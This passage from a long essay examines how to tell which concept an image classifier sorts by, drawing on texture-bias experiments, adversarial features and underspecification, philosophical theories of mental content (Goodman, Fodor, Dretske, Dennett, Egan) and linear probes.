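| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Removing local shape harmed the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that cutting a picture into 36 squares also adds edges that natural photographs don't have, so those edges may have caused some of the damage. But they can't easily explain the difference between the two versions of ResNet-50, which have the same architecture and were tested with the same squares. The results also varied with the subject matter. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it generally depended more on colour,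 and when they trained it on aerial and satellite images, it depended more on texture.

The two experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Suppose a sorter can recognise a cat by its outline alone or by its fur alone. Removing either one does no harm, so by the second experiment's standard the sorter relies on neither. Yet when the outline and the fur point to different animals, the sorter may follow the fur every time. The first experiment tests which property prevails in such a conflict, while the second tests which property the sorter can't do without. Someone who asks which concept guides a classifier could reasonably want to know either.

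Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raised a more basic problem with the repainted images, which is that people often can't tell what is in them. Their participants' agreement about the textures was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kim and colleagues also objected to reporting the result as a ratio, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%, although the first can hardly recognise anything.

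The replacement set has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, are recognisable mainly by shape, and ten, such as strawberries, mainly by texture. The network ranks all its labels for each image, and it scores 1 if the correct label comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. ResNet-50's texture score made up 0.49 of its total on these images, almost an even balance, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the older images.

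Kim and colleagues also tested six more recent models: three versions of OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and three of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. All six favoured shape on the new images, but the results for OpenCLIP on the older images were inconclusive. These models turn images into vectors that other programs can use, and the result may not carry over to conversational systems that answer questions about pictures.

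The new images are easier to interpret, but they no longer put shape and texture in conflict. They test how well a network recognises hourglasses from shape alone and strawberries from texture alone. A network could do equally well at both and still rely on texture when the two conflict. The new test is therefore a better measure of which cues a network can use, but it only partly answers the original question of which cue the network relies on when both are present.

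### Two predictors of one label

With photographs, nobody knows exactly how well shape or texture predicts the label. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) avoids this problem by using artificial data. In one experiment, each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy clue to the label, which a single layer of a network can extract. The second half contained a hard clue, which requires combining digits, such as checking whether exactly one of two digits is a 1. The hard clue predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They then tested each network on new strings in which one of the clues was unrelated to the label.

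When the easy clue was nearly useless, the networks used the hard one. But once the easy clue was right in 80% of cases, they already relied on it more, even though the hard clue was still more accurate. So we can't infer a classifier's sorting criterion from which property would have been most accurate.

Hermann and Lampinen also made pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, a probe could recover colour from the trained network almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture were the equally predictive features, the probe recovered shape better. Geirhos and colleagues found the reverse, so whether a convolutional network favours texture probably depends on its data. The two findings also concern different things, since a probe shows what information a network contains, and the network may not use it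 all. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes how far an ImageNet network represents shape from how much shape contributes to the network's decisions.

Researchers call a property a shortcut if it works on the training data but fails in the situations people care about. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from a program for diagnosing skin lesions. Doctors had used surgical ink to mark lesions they believed to be cancerous, and the program came to rely heavily on the ink. This didn't help anyone who wanted a diagnosis before a doctor had made one. But ink is a worse criterion than a ragged edge only because of the program's purpose. Both predicted the label, and the ink may have carried information missing from the picture of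 the lesion, since the doctors knew things about their patients that no photograph shows.

### Equal scores, different sorters

Researchers usually test a classifier on labelled examples that they set aside before training. These cases are new to the classifier, but shape and colour, or lesions and ink, go together in them just as they did in training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different classifiers that do equally well on such a test. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. All 50 classifiers got about 75.9% of the test photographs right, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 percentage points.

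The researchers then degraded the photographs. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Some copies were much more accurate than others on these versions, and their scores on clean photographs were not useful for predicting which ones. On ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers for about half the pictures. This is weaker evidence than the pixelation result, where the copies differed in how often they were right. The copies got only about a quarter of the ObjectNet pictures right, and two classifiers that are usually wrong can easily disagree by making different mistakes.

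D'Amour and colleagues found similar behavior in medical classifiers. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. They then compared how well the probabilities given by two of these networks matched the actual frequency of disease. The results were nearly identical for the four types of camera used for the training photographs, but clearly different for a fifth type. Ten networks for skin conditions also varied in accuracy across skin types, though chance could account for the variation for most skin types.

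How ResNet-50 sorts new cases depends on its starting weights, just as the single unit's sorting does. The question "Which concept does ResNet-50 sort by?" is therefore not well-formed unless it specifies a trained copy. Each copy has to be tested separately, on new cases that break up the combinations of features found in training.

### Patterns people do not see

In the experiments so far, the experimenters knew which properties to separate. They could make an image of a cat with an elephant's skin because people have words for shape and texture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers also sort by properties nobody would have thought to test. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, too slightly for people to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. Many researchers had treated such errors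 as flukes, but Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alterations change something that predicts the label.

They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, shifted so that its average is zero. Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average of y · f(x + δ) is also above zero when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. A feature can fit these definitions whether or not people can perceive it.

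To show that such features exist in ordinary photographs, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that an existing classifier would assign it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. In one version, the new label depended on the old one, so that, for example, every cat became a "dog" and every dog a "horse". To a human eye, the whole training set was mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. A network that had learned from ears and tails would have called cats dogs and scored close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right, while guessing would give 10%. When the new labels were chosen at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

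The network must have learned something from the tiny alterations that is also true of real cats and dogs. If so, some classifiers are in a similar position to the owner of Brandom's "grivey" wand, except that the label is "cat" and the people reading it assume they know what it means. Ilyas and colleagues remark that, to a classifier, a tail is no more natural than any other equally predictive feature.

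*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges this account by examining how the supposed features fare outside training with labels, for example in networks that learn from unlabelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples largely to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the patterns for different features overlap. In small artificial models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the models could be fooled. They also found that training a model to resist adversarial examples reduced its superposition.

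Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts. He gave small models 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, to compress into 20 dimensions, and counted the weak ones as non-robust. Models trained against adversarial alterations dropped exactly those 70. The result fits both accounts, but the models did not sort anything, and the design made the result likely. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the models had to reconstruct their inputs, so dropping the weak features added very little error.

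The dispute matters to the question of concepts because the two accounts describe the same wrong answer differently. A network might answer "dog" when shown a slightly altered picture of a cat. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about this case, the picture now has a property that dogs in photographs tend to have, and the network has applied its own criterion correctly. If the cause is overlap between internal patterns, the network has registered something that isn't in the picture and has misapplied its criterion. Both could happen in one network, and the label "dog" wouldn't show which had occurred. Ilyas and colleagues allow that some adversarial examples have other causes.

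### Compared to what?

A sorter can settle on ink or invisible patterns instead of the thing people care about in the picture, partly because of how training selects among properties that work equally well, and partly because of what the sorter has had to tell apart. Harnad, in *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?*, illustrates the second reason with Russian immigrants who pick wild mushrooms in the United States. The features they rely on always worked back home, but those features only had to distinguish the edible mushrooms of one region from the poisonous ones that grow beside them, and America has different poisonous mushrooms.

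Harnad calls the things outside a category its complement. He argues that in practice the complement consists of the alternatives that a learner has met and might confuse with members of the category. If it included everything else in the universe, the search for distinguishing features might never end. He illustrates this with a machine that distinguishes pictures of trees from pictures of animals by running a line across the lower part of each image. If the line crosses two or more things, the machine labels the picture "animal", and otherwise "tree". This rule works until the machine is shown a stork standing on one leg or a tree with a forked trunk.

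At the extreme, a category may have no complement, meaning that nothing falls outside it. Harnad points to some people and calls each one a "laylek", then does the same with objects, events and ideas, until everything is a laylek. His audience still can't say what a laylek is, despite all the examples, because they haven't seen anything that isn't one.

The same reasoning applies to the pigeons, which only had to tell Monet from Picasso or benign tissue from malignant. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* notes that most animal studies use only two categories, and that shortcuts that work with two would fail with more. The macaques in that study had to sort pictures into four categories at once. ImageNet has a thousand categories, which rules out many crude shortcuts, but none of those categories covers cat-shaped objects with elephant skin.

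That complicates the interpretation of every test described above. Training didn't require ResNet-50 to classify such animals in any particular way. Its weights still determine an answer, and that answer is a fact about the network. But the Russian who picks a poisonous mushroom in Georgia, USA, has also sorted a new case, and we wouldn't conclude that he had never been looking for edible mushrooms. He was relying on features that no longer indicated them. A new case can show that the features a sorter uses don't always match a category. It is harder to tell from the answer alone whether the sorter was aiming at that category and missed, or was never aiming at it, and much may depend on whether it can recognise a mistake.

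The answers that testers allow also affect the result. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose three best guesses for a picture are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order. If the testers allow only "cat" and "dog" as answers, they will record that the network recognised a cat.

### What new cases cannot separate

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. The standard test set contains 10,000 pictures. Whatever answers a classifier gives on those, countless rules fit them but give different answers on other pictures. Most of these rules are as contrived as "a triangle, unless it is small and blue", and it's reasonable to give them little weight. But doing so relies on an expectation about what networks tend to learn, and the relabelled cats and dogs give us reason not to assume that networks learn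 what people find natural.

Even thorough tests may reveal a criterion that no word describes. The single unit, with its weights of 3.1 on shape and 3.0 on colour, sorts by a weighted sum of triangularity and redness, which has no name in English. On the eight figures it puts every triangle in the "yes" group, just as it would if it sorted by shape alone. But if shape can vary by degrees, a blue triangle with its corners filed down might be coded as 0.5 for shape instead of 1. Its score would be 3.1 × 0.5 − 3.0 = −1.45, and the probability of "yes" would fall to about 19%, while a red figure with the same corners would still get a high probability of "yes". A large network may combine thousands of such quantities, so asking whether it uses shape or texture may wrongly assume that it uses only one.

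As Fodor argued, more testing can't distinguish between necessarily coextensive predicates. An engineer who wanted to separate TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL might still try damaged drawings. She could erase the middle of each side, leaving three corners, or erase the corners, leaving three separate lines. If the network answered "triangle" only when the corners were there, she would have good reason to think it depended on corners, but not that it was sorting by TRIANGLE rather than TRILATERAL. Neither drawing shows a closed figure, so neither shows a triangle or a closed trilateral, and a sorter that was perfect by either standard would reject both.

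## Evidence from training history

If a network answers "triangle" to a figure with one corner rubbed out, the answer alone doesn't show whether the network has made a mistake. That depends on what the answer is about. Many philosophers try to determine what a state is about from its history, looking at what caused it and what purpose it came to serve. Trained classifiers seem well suited to this approach because their history is short and often recorded. Engineers can keep every training picture, every label and a record of how the weights changed.

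### Two rules with the same loss

Suppose a training set has n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. The loss of a rule f is usually an average of penalties:

L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for an answer, given the correct label. If rules f and g give the same answer to every training input, every term in the sum is the same for both, so L(f) = L(g). This is true for any n, no matter how much the rules differ on other inputs.

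Comparing the rules by their probability gives the same result. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of f against g after training are the odds before training multiplied by P(labels | f) / P(labels | g). If both rules predict the labels equally well, that fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, which can favor one rule, but this is an inductive bias, like the starting weights in the eight-figure example.

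In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known illustration of this problem. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two hypotheses imply different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

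Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman thought we rely on "green" rather than "grue" because we have a long record of using "green" in predictions.

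A network that has learned to answer "yes" to photographs of green stones will keep doing so after the date when "grue" switches from green to blue, provided that its weights stay fixed and its input doesn't include the date. But if its "yes" meant "grue", these answers would become mistakes at midnight, even though nothing inside the network had changed. Hardly anyone would accept that interpretation, but the training examples don't rule it out, so something else about the network or its history has to.

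### Dogs, and foxes at dusk

According to causal theories of content, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the recent versions to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. He pointed out that a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because of her role in producing it.

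Suppose a state in an animal's brain, or a unit in a network, becomes active in front of dogs and also when a fox crosses the garden at dusk. If it is about whatever causes it, then it means "dog or fox at dusk", and its response to the fox is correct, even though we would like to call that response a mistake. The same reasoning would make any other mistake correct. Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem. A theory of content has to solve it because thoughts can be false, unlike tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but can't be false beliefs about it.

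One solution is to count only what causes D in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. That excludes the fox at dusk. But even in good light, a dog activates D only through a pattern on the retina, and the theory has to explain why D means the dog and not the pattern. Fodor also asked why D should mean the same thing in bad light as in good light. It could equally mean "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light.

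Fred Dretske appealed to learning instead. While an animal is learning, a teacher ensures that D comes to respond to dogs. D acquires the function of indicating dogs, so a later activation by a fox is an error. Fodor objected that there is no clear moment at which learning stops. This is a serious problem for children but a minor one for most classifiers, whose weights stop changing at a known step. His other objection applies to both. A fox that activates D the day after training ends would also have activated it the day before. D was therefore already disposed to respond to both dogs and foxes at dusk when training ended, so the training history is consistent with D meaning either "dog" or "dog or fox at dusk".

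A defender could reply that if the person labelling the photographs had come across that fox, she would have labelled it "not a dog", and further training would have weakened the response. But she would have done so because she had dogs in mind, so this reply explains the response's content by the content of her thoughts. That doesn't help a philosopher who wants to explain how anything comes to have content in the first place. It is less of a problem for a classifier's labels, which could get their meaning from people, as the percent sign does. But this doesn't explain how units in a network's middle layers could have content, since nobody labels them.

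Fodor's own solution is asymmetric dependence. Foxes activate D only because dogs do, since a fox has this effect by being mistaken for a dog. If dogs stopped activating D, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, perhaps because the animal's night vision improved, dogs would still activate it. On Fodor's theory, D means the cause on which all its other causes depend. The dependence has to hold at a single time, not just in the order of learning. Otherwise, the theory would wrongly imply that salivation means food when a dog salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food.

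Critics have pointed out that an electrode could activate D whether or not dogs ever do. Engineers do something similar to networks when they set a unit's activation by hand, so almost every unit can be activated in a way that doesn't depend on dogs or on anything else it might represent. Another problem is that people called both jadeite and nephrite jade before chemists could tell the two minerals apart. Neither could have stopped activating a person's "jade" state without the other stopping too, so the dependence runs in both directions and the theory can't be used to determine which mineral the state represents. The same is true of three-angled and three-sided figures. Critics also ask why foxes' ability to activate D should depend on dogs' ability to do so. The obvious answer, that the animal takes foxes for dogs, relies on the kind of fact the theory was supposed to explain.

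### What a frog's snap is for

A column of mercury rises with temperature, but air pressure affects it too. It is a thermometer and not a pressure gauge because people use it to measure temperature. A brain has no such user, but natural selection might take the user's place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of these theories usually identify the function of a biological item with what natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it for.

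The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at any small dark thing moving past. The thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. If the state that triggers the snap has the function of indicating flies, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Appealing to functions therefore has an advantage over simple causal theories, on which it is hard to explain how there can be mistakes. But several functions fit the frog's history, and what counts as a mistake depends on which of them the state has.

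| If the state means | Snap at a fly | Snap at an edible beetle | Snap at a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| "food" | correct | correct | mistaken |
| "small dark moving thing" | correct | correct | correct |
| "fly or pellet" | correct | mistaken | correct |

The frog behaves the same way in every row. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that the philosopher Karen Neander takes the corresponding state in toads to represent small, dark, moving objects. She bases this on what the state evolved to respond to. Others ask what made the response beneficial, which suggests "food", because pellets never nourished a frog. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* names more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to settle such cases, and describes the problem as a main reason many people think the whole project may fail.

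Training strengthened a skin-lesion classifier's response to surgical ink because ink predicted the label "cancer". When a doctor has marked a harmless mole with ink, the internal state behind that response is correct if its function is to indicate ink and mistaken if its function is to indicate cancer. The training records show why the response grew stronger, but that explanation is compatible with both functions.

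### Small balls and green balls

Training might still exclude some properties that merely accompany the ones that matter. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, explains how with a toy that sorts coloured balls. The red balls are the largest, the yellow ones are smaller and the green ones are the smallest. The toy contains a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. They fall because they are small, not because they are green, since a small ball painted red would fall just as well.

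Sober describes this as selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size. In biology, there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, and any heart that does one does the other. But there was probably selection only for pumping, and the noise was a side effect.

Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection could distinguish between traits that always occur together in a population. They accepted that a scientist can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by serving each without the other, but argued that evolution has no mind and runs no such tests. Sober replied that the tests only reveal a causal fact that was already there. Biologists can disable one of two genes that always occur together and see which of them affects survival. In *Fodor's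 Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) points out that Fodor himself had earlier discussed a similar toy that lets through only round marbles, all of them red, and had accepted that round green marbles would have gone through.

Sober seems right about this, and his distinction applies to training as well. Suppose someone drew all the triangles in a training set on Tuesdays and everything else on other days, but the network receives no information about the day. The trained network answers "yes" to every drawing made on a Tuesday, but training didn't select for the day, because the day did nothing to lower the loss. In the eight-figure example, we can't use the distinction to decide between shape and colour, because increasing either weight lowered the loss and so training selected for both.

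Sober's distinction between "selection for" and "selection of" is also less helpful with the frog. According to Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, the most common reply to the frog problem relies on this distinction, and a well-known paper by Goode and Griffiths attacked that reply. The frog noticed its prey because it was small, dark and moving, and benefited from catching it because it was food. Both facts contributed to the frog's survival, whereas the colour of the balls in Sober's example has no effect on whether they fall.

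Necessarily coextensive properties are even harder to distinguish. A ball less than 1 cm across also has a circumference of less than about 3.14 cm. Changing a sphere's diameter always changes its circumference, so no experiment could show that a ball fell because of its diameter and not its circumference. Sober's definition allows for a difference, since he notes that a statement of the form "having this trait caused that result" can be true under one description of a thing's traits and false under another that picks out the same things. But his examples all involve traits that can be separated, at least in a laboratory. The sides and angles of a triangle can't be separated, so whenever training rewarded a network for accepting a three-angled figure, it also rewarded it for accepting a three-sided one.

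Sober also accepts that the toy doesn't determine which balls count as successes. Someone sieving flour wants what falls through, while someone panning for gold wants what stays behind. In evolution, success means surviving and reproducing, and in training, engineers define it by choosing the labels and the loss.

### A coin machine in Panama

If people's purposes can determine what a machine is for, the meaning of its states might change when those purposes change. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, illustrates this with a "two-bitser", a device that accepts US quarters in a drinks machine. A quarter puts the device in a state that Dennett calls Q. Some metal discs do the same, and then its entering Q counts as an error only because the designers and owners want it to detect quarters.

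Suppose someone ships the device to Panama, where for some years quarter-balboa coins had the same weight, size and metal as American quarters. Dennett holds that if a drinks company there chose the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the device detects them correctly from the first coin, and accepting an American quarter is now an error. This is so although nothing inside the device has changed, and it would be so even if a counter inside still recorded its ten years of service in the United States. If the device had arrived by accident, its response to the first coin would have meant nothing until somebody saw a use for it.

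The same could happen to a classifier. A company might train a network to find rust in photographs of bridges, and a museum might discover that it also picks out a certain stain on old paper. If the museum adopts a copy to find those stains, the two copies have the same weights and produce the same activations for any given picture. On Dennett's view, a "yes" from the company's copy is about rust, while a "yes" from the museum's copy is about stains. Both copies have the same original training, so the relevant history has to include what people did with the network afterwards.

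Fodor would have accepted most of this for a coin machine like the two-bitser, since he thought artefacts only borrow their meaning from people. He and Dennett disagreed about human beings. Suppose someone secretly takes a man to a planet where animals called schmorses look exactly like horses. Fodor's side holds that when the man looks at a schmorse, there is a fact about whether he believes he sees a horse. Dennett denies that there is any deeper fact about the man than about the two-bitser. If Dennett is right, showing that a classifier's content depends on its users doesn't show that it differs from us.

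### The stop-sign detector

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks. They imagine a network called StopSignDetector that makes a light blink when given a photograph of a stop sign. Engineers trained it on one pile of photographs with stop signs and another without. The network responds directly to some very complicated property of the pixels, which Cappelen and Dever call S and which perhaps no human mind could grasp. It seems natural to call it a stop-sign detector because it also responds reliably to stop signs. From the training, however, we can conclude only that most pictures in the first pile had S and most in the second lacked it. In adversarially altered pictures, S and stop signs may not occur together. Two networks trained on the same pictures may also treat new ones differently, and Cappelen and Dever infer that such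 networks detect different properties.

Studying only the network's workings would at best reveal S. If the light blinks at an altered picture with no stop sign in it, we can call that a mistake only by assuming that the blink is about stop signs, and Cappelen and Dever argue that facts outside the network have to justify that assumption. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Its engineers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With different training data, the same program could have estimated political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever suggest that SmartCredit's output is about credit risk because of its causal history. They base this on Saul Kripke's theory of names, according to which later speakers use a name to refer to whoever first received it, even if they know little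 about that person.

The book's central claim is that examining a system's internal computational structure can't reveal such content. This is convincing for labels, since the people who wrote them had stop signs in mind. A label might even inherit a distinction that no test on pictures could reveal. If the people who labelled the triangles thought of them as three-angled, the output "triangle" might mean "three-angled" and not "three-sided".

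But the label would inherit this meaning however the network worked. SmartCredit's score would presumably be about credit risk even if the program had ended up using only applicants' postcodes. Lucie can learn from the outside facts what her score means, but to predict which applicants the program will treat unfairly, she would need to know which properties it responds to. Two classifiers whose labels have the same meaning could sort by quite different properties.

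Cappelen and Dever also consider doing without content and treating the blinking light as evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire. They reply that this requires the light to go along with stop signs in new cases, and that the example of S gives us reason to doubt that it will. They suspect that a good theory of when such evidence is reliable would end up close to a theory of content. They also point out that people have always explained their own decisions without knowing anything about their neurons. This doesn't show that internal structure is irrelevant to explaining a decision, though they find that conclusion tempting. Chemistry is relevant to why bread rises, even though people cooked for thousands of years without knowing any.

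### Content from internal structure

Other theorists hold that at least some content comes from a network's internal organisation. A map represents a town partly because its marks have the same spatial relations to each other as the streets do. Similarly, a network might represent colours by vectors that are closer together when the colours look more alike.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that structure of this kind helps the words in a language model refer to things. A language model is a network trained to predict missing or upcoming words. Researchers have produced bilingual dictionaries by matching the arrangement of word vectors in one language to the arrangement in another, without using any translations. Søgaard thinks this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words. The successful matching shows that the two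 arrangements are alike, but it is less clear that this likeness connects either of them to the world. Søgaard distinguishes this weaker kind of reference from reference to things themselves.

Søgaard also objects to some historical theories. Suppose only models that have learned from human feedback can refer to things. A model might already be so good that this training leaves it unchanged. It would then be identical to a copy that never had the training, yet only one of them could refer. Søgaard finds this absurd, especially since people copy models all the time. But Dennett accepts a similar result for coin machines, and it isn't absurd in general for identical things to differ because of their history, as a real coin and a perfect forgery do. The objection is stronger if content is supposed to explain what a model does, since the two copies behave identically.

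Structure alone also doesn't determine what a network's directions represent. The eight figures can be placed at the corners of a cube, with one direction for shape, one for colour and one for size. If we swap the directions for shape and colour, every distance between corners stays the same. So if a network had captured only these distances, nothing would make one direction represent shape and the other colour. Larger structures may be less symmetrical, but Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several sets of properties can share a structure. Søgaard settles on a compromise in which internal structure largely fixes concepts such as colours, while the way people pass words on to each other fixes what proper names refer to.

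Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against several theories rather than defending one. They argue that the models have internal states that carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without providing the rules or an image of the board. A probe could recover from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers changed the relevant activations, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

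Goldstein and Levinstein address the selection condition by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection preserves traits that help an organism reproduce, and training preserves weights that reduce prediction error. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. They consider this difference irrelevant because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They also respond to the objection that a model trained only on text has no causal contact with cats. They argue that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing causes the model's activations.

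The comparison with evolution is reasonable, but it raises the same problem as the frog example. Training rewarded Othello-GPT for predicting moves. Suppose one of its states is active whenever there is a black disc on a certain square. The state might represent the disc, or it might represent that the list of moves is of the kind that leaves a black disc there. In every legal game the two occur together, and both help to predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the network can also predict suitable moves for boards that no legal game could produce. No legal list of moves corresponds to such a board, so this is some evidence that the state represents the disc. But this evidence comes from altering the network, not from its training history.

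Goldstein and Levinstein also take their evidence from different models. Much of their evidence about structure, for example, comes from GPT-3, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. They allow that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree. They make a good case that language models represent something, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They say less about how to choose between rival contents for the same state.

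### Content as a gloss

There may often be no single correct choice. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, calls it "something of a fool's errand" to decide exactly what the frog's state represents. She distinguishes two parts of a scientific account of a mechanism, such as one in the visual system. The theory proper describes the mathematical function the mechanism computes, such as how quickly brightness changes from point to point across an image. The mechanism would compute the same function if it were part of an ear. When scientists add that it represents the edges of objects, they supply what Egan calls an intentional gloss, which helps explain how computing that function enables an animal to see.

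Egan imagines a mechanism called Visua whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows. A textbook for Earth can describe the mechanism as representing edges, and one for the other planet can describe it as representing shadows. A textbook for both markets could use "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. In Egan's story, this combined edition sells badly because readers on Earth find it hard to use. All three descriptions fit the mechanism, and the choice between them depends partly on what readers want explained.

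Noam Chomsky goes further and holds that the science should not discuss what such states represent at all. Egan keeps such talk because scientists set out to explain successes such as seeing or grasping an object, and have to connect the mathematics to them. This need also limits which glosses are acceptable. Visua's states must help the animal see, so nobody could gloss them as representing smells. A mechanism misrepresents something when its usual computation fails to accomplish the task the theory is meant to explain.

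On Egan's view, the theory proper of a classifier would describe how the network turns pixel values into scores, and "it detects stop signs" would be a gloss. Like Cappelen and Dever, Egan looks outside the network for content, but she doubts that any natural relation between a state and the world would pick out one content, so she leaves part of the choice to the people giving the explanation. Those people must already have thoughts with content to supply a gloss, so it is hard to see how all content could be of this kind. But her view fits the units inside a network quite well. If a unit responds to triangles, an engineer could describe it as detecting three-angled figures or three-sided ones. An engineer who wanted to explain why the unit fails on drawings with rounded corners would have a good reason to choose "three-angled".

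## Evidence from reading internal states

To learn whether a unit detects three-angled or three-sided figures, an engineer must first find a unit, or a pattern across several units, that correlates with triangles. Nearly all methods for finding such patterns require a person either to supply examples of a concept or to recognise a concept in examples the method has picked out. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, regards this as the methods' main weakness. Examples give only part of a concept's extension, and other concepts share that part. The internal evidence may therefore fit several descriptions of what the network detects, just as the network's answers do.

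### A probe trained on four figures

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects one layer's activations for a set of inputs and labels each input, for example as "triangle" or "not a triangle". The network's weights stay fixed. The probe has one weight for each unit in the layer, and training adjusts these weights to make the weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, positive for triangles and negative for everything else. The trained weights define a direction in the layer's vector space. The researcher then measures how accurately the probe sorts examples not used in training. If the accuracy is high, researchers often say that the layer represents the property.

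Suppose a network that sorts the eight figures has a layer with two units. As in the earlier code, +1 stands for a triangle and for red. Unit A adds the numbers for shape and colour, and unit B subtracts the number for colour from the number for shape. Neither unit responds to size.

| Figure | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| red triangle | 2 | 0 |
| blue square | −2 | 0 |
| blue triangle | 0 | 2 |
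| red square | 0 | −2 |

The engineer trains a probe for "triangle" on the four labelled figures, two red triangles and two blue squares. Unit B is zero for all four, so training never changes its weight, which stays at zero if it started there. The weight on unit A grows, and the probe soon classifies every figure correctly. Its direction is (1, 0), along which shape and colour count equally. A probe for "red" trained on the same figures would learn the same direction and be just as accurate. The probe for "triangle" gives a blue triangle a score of exactly zero, so it can't classify that figure.

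Testing the probe on more red triangles and blue squares wouldn't reveal this, so the engineer needs counterexamples. Once she adds blue triangles, labelled "triangle", and red squares, labelled "not a triangle", the probe has to use both units. Starting from zero, the two weights grow equally, and the probe learns the direction (1, 1). A + B is twice the number for shape, so colour cancels out.

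Counterexamples would also have revealed a layer with no information about shape. If both units had registered only colour, the first probe would still have sorted its four figures perfectly. But a red triangle and a red square would have produced identical activations, so no probe could have given them different labels.

Räz's objection covers two problems, one much harder than the other. Better examples can separate shape from colour, but no drawing could make the repaired probe distinguish three-angled figures from three-sided ones. To get better examples, he recommends artificial data in which people have labelled intermediate properties, such as textures and body parts, as well as the final classes. He expects a principled system for choosing those labels to be hard to find, and the engineer could remove colour from her probe only because she had thought of it.

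### Concept activation vectors

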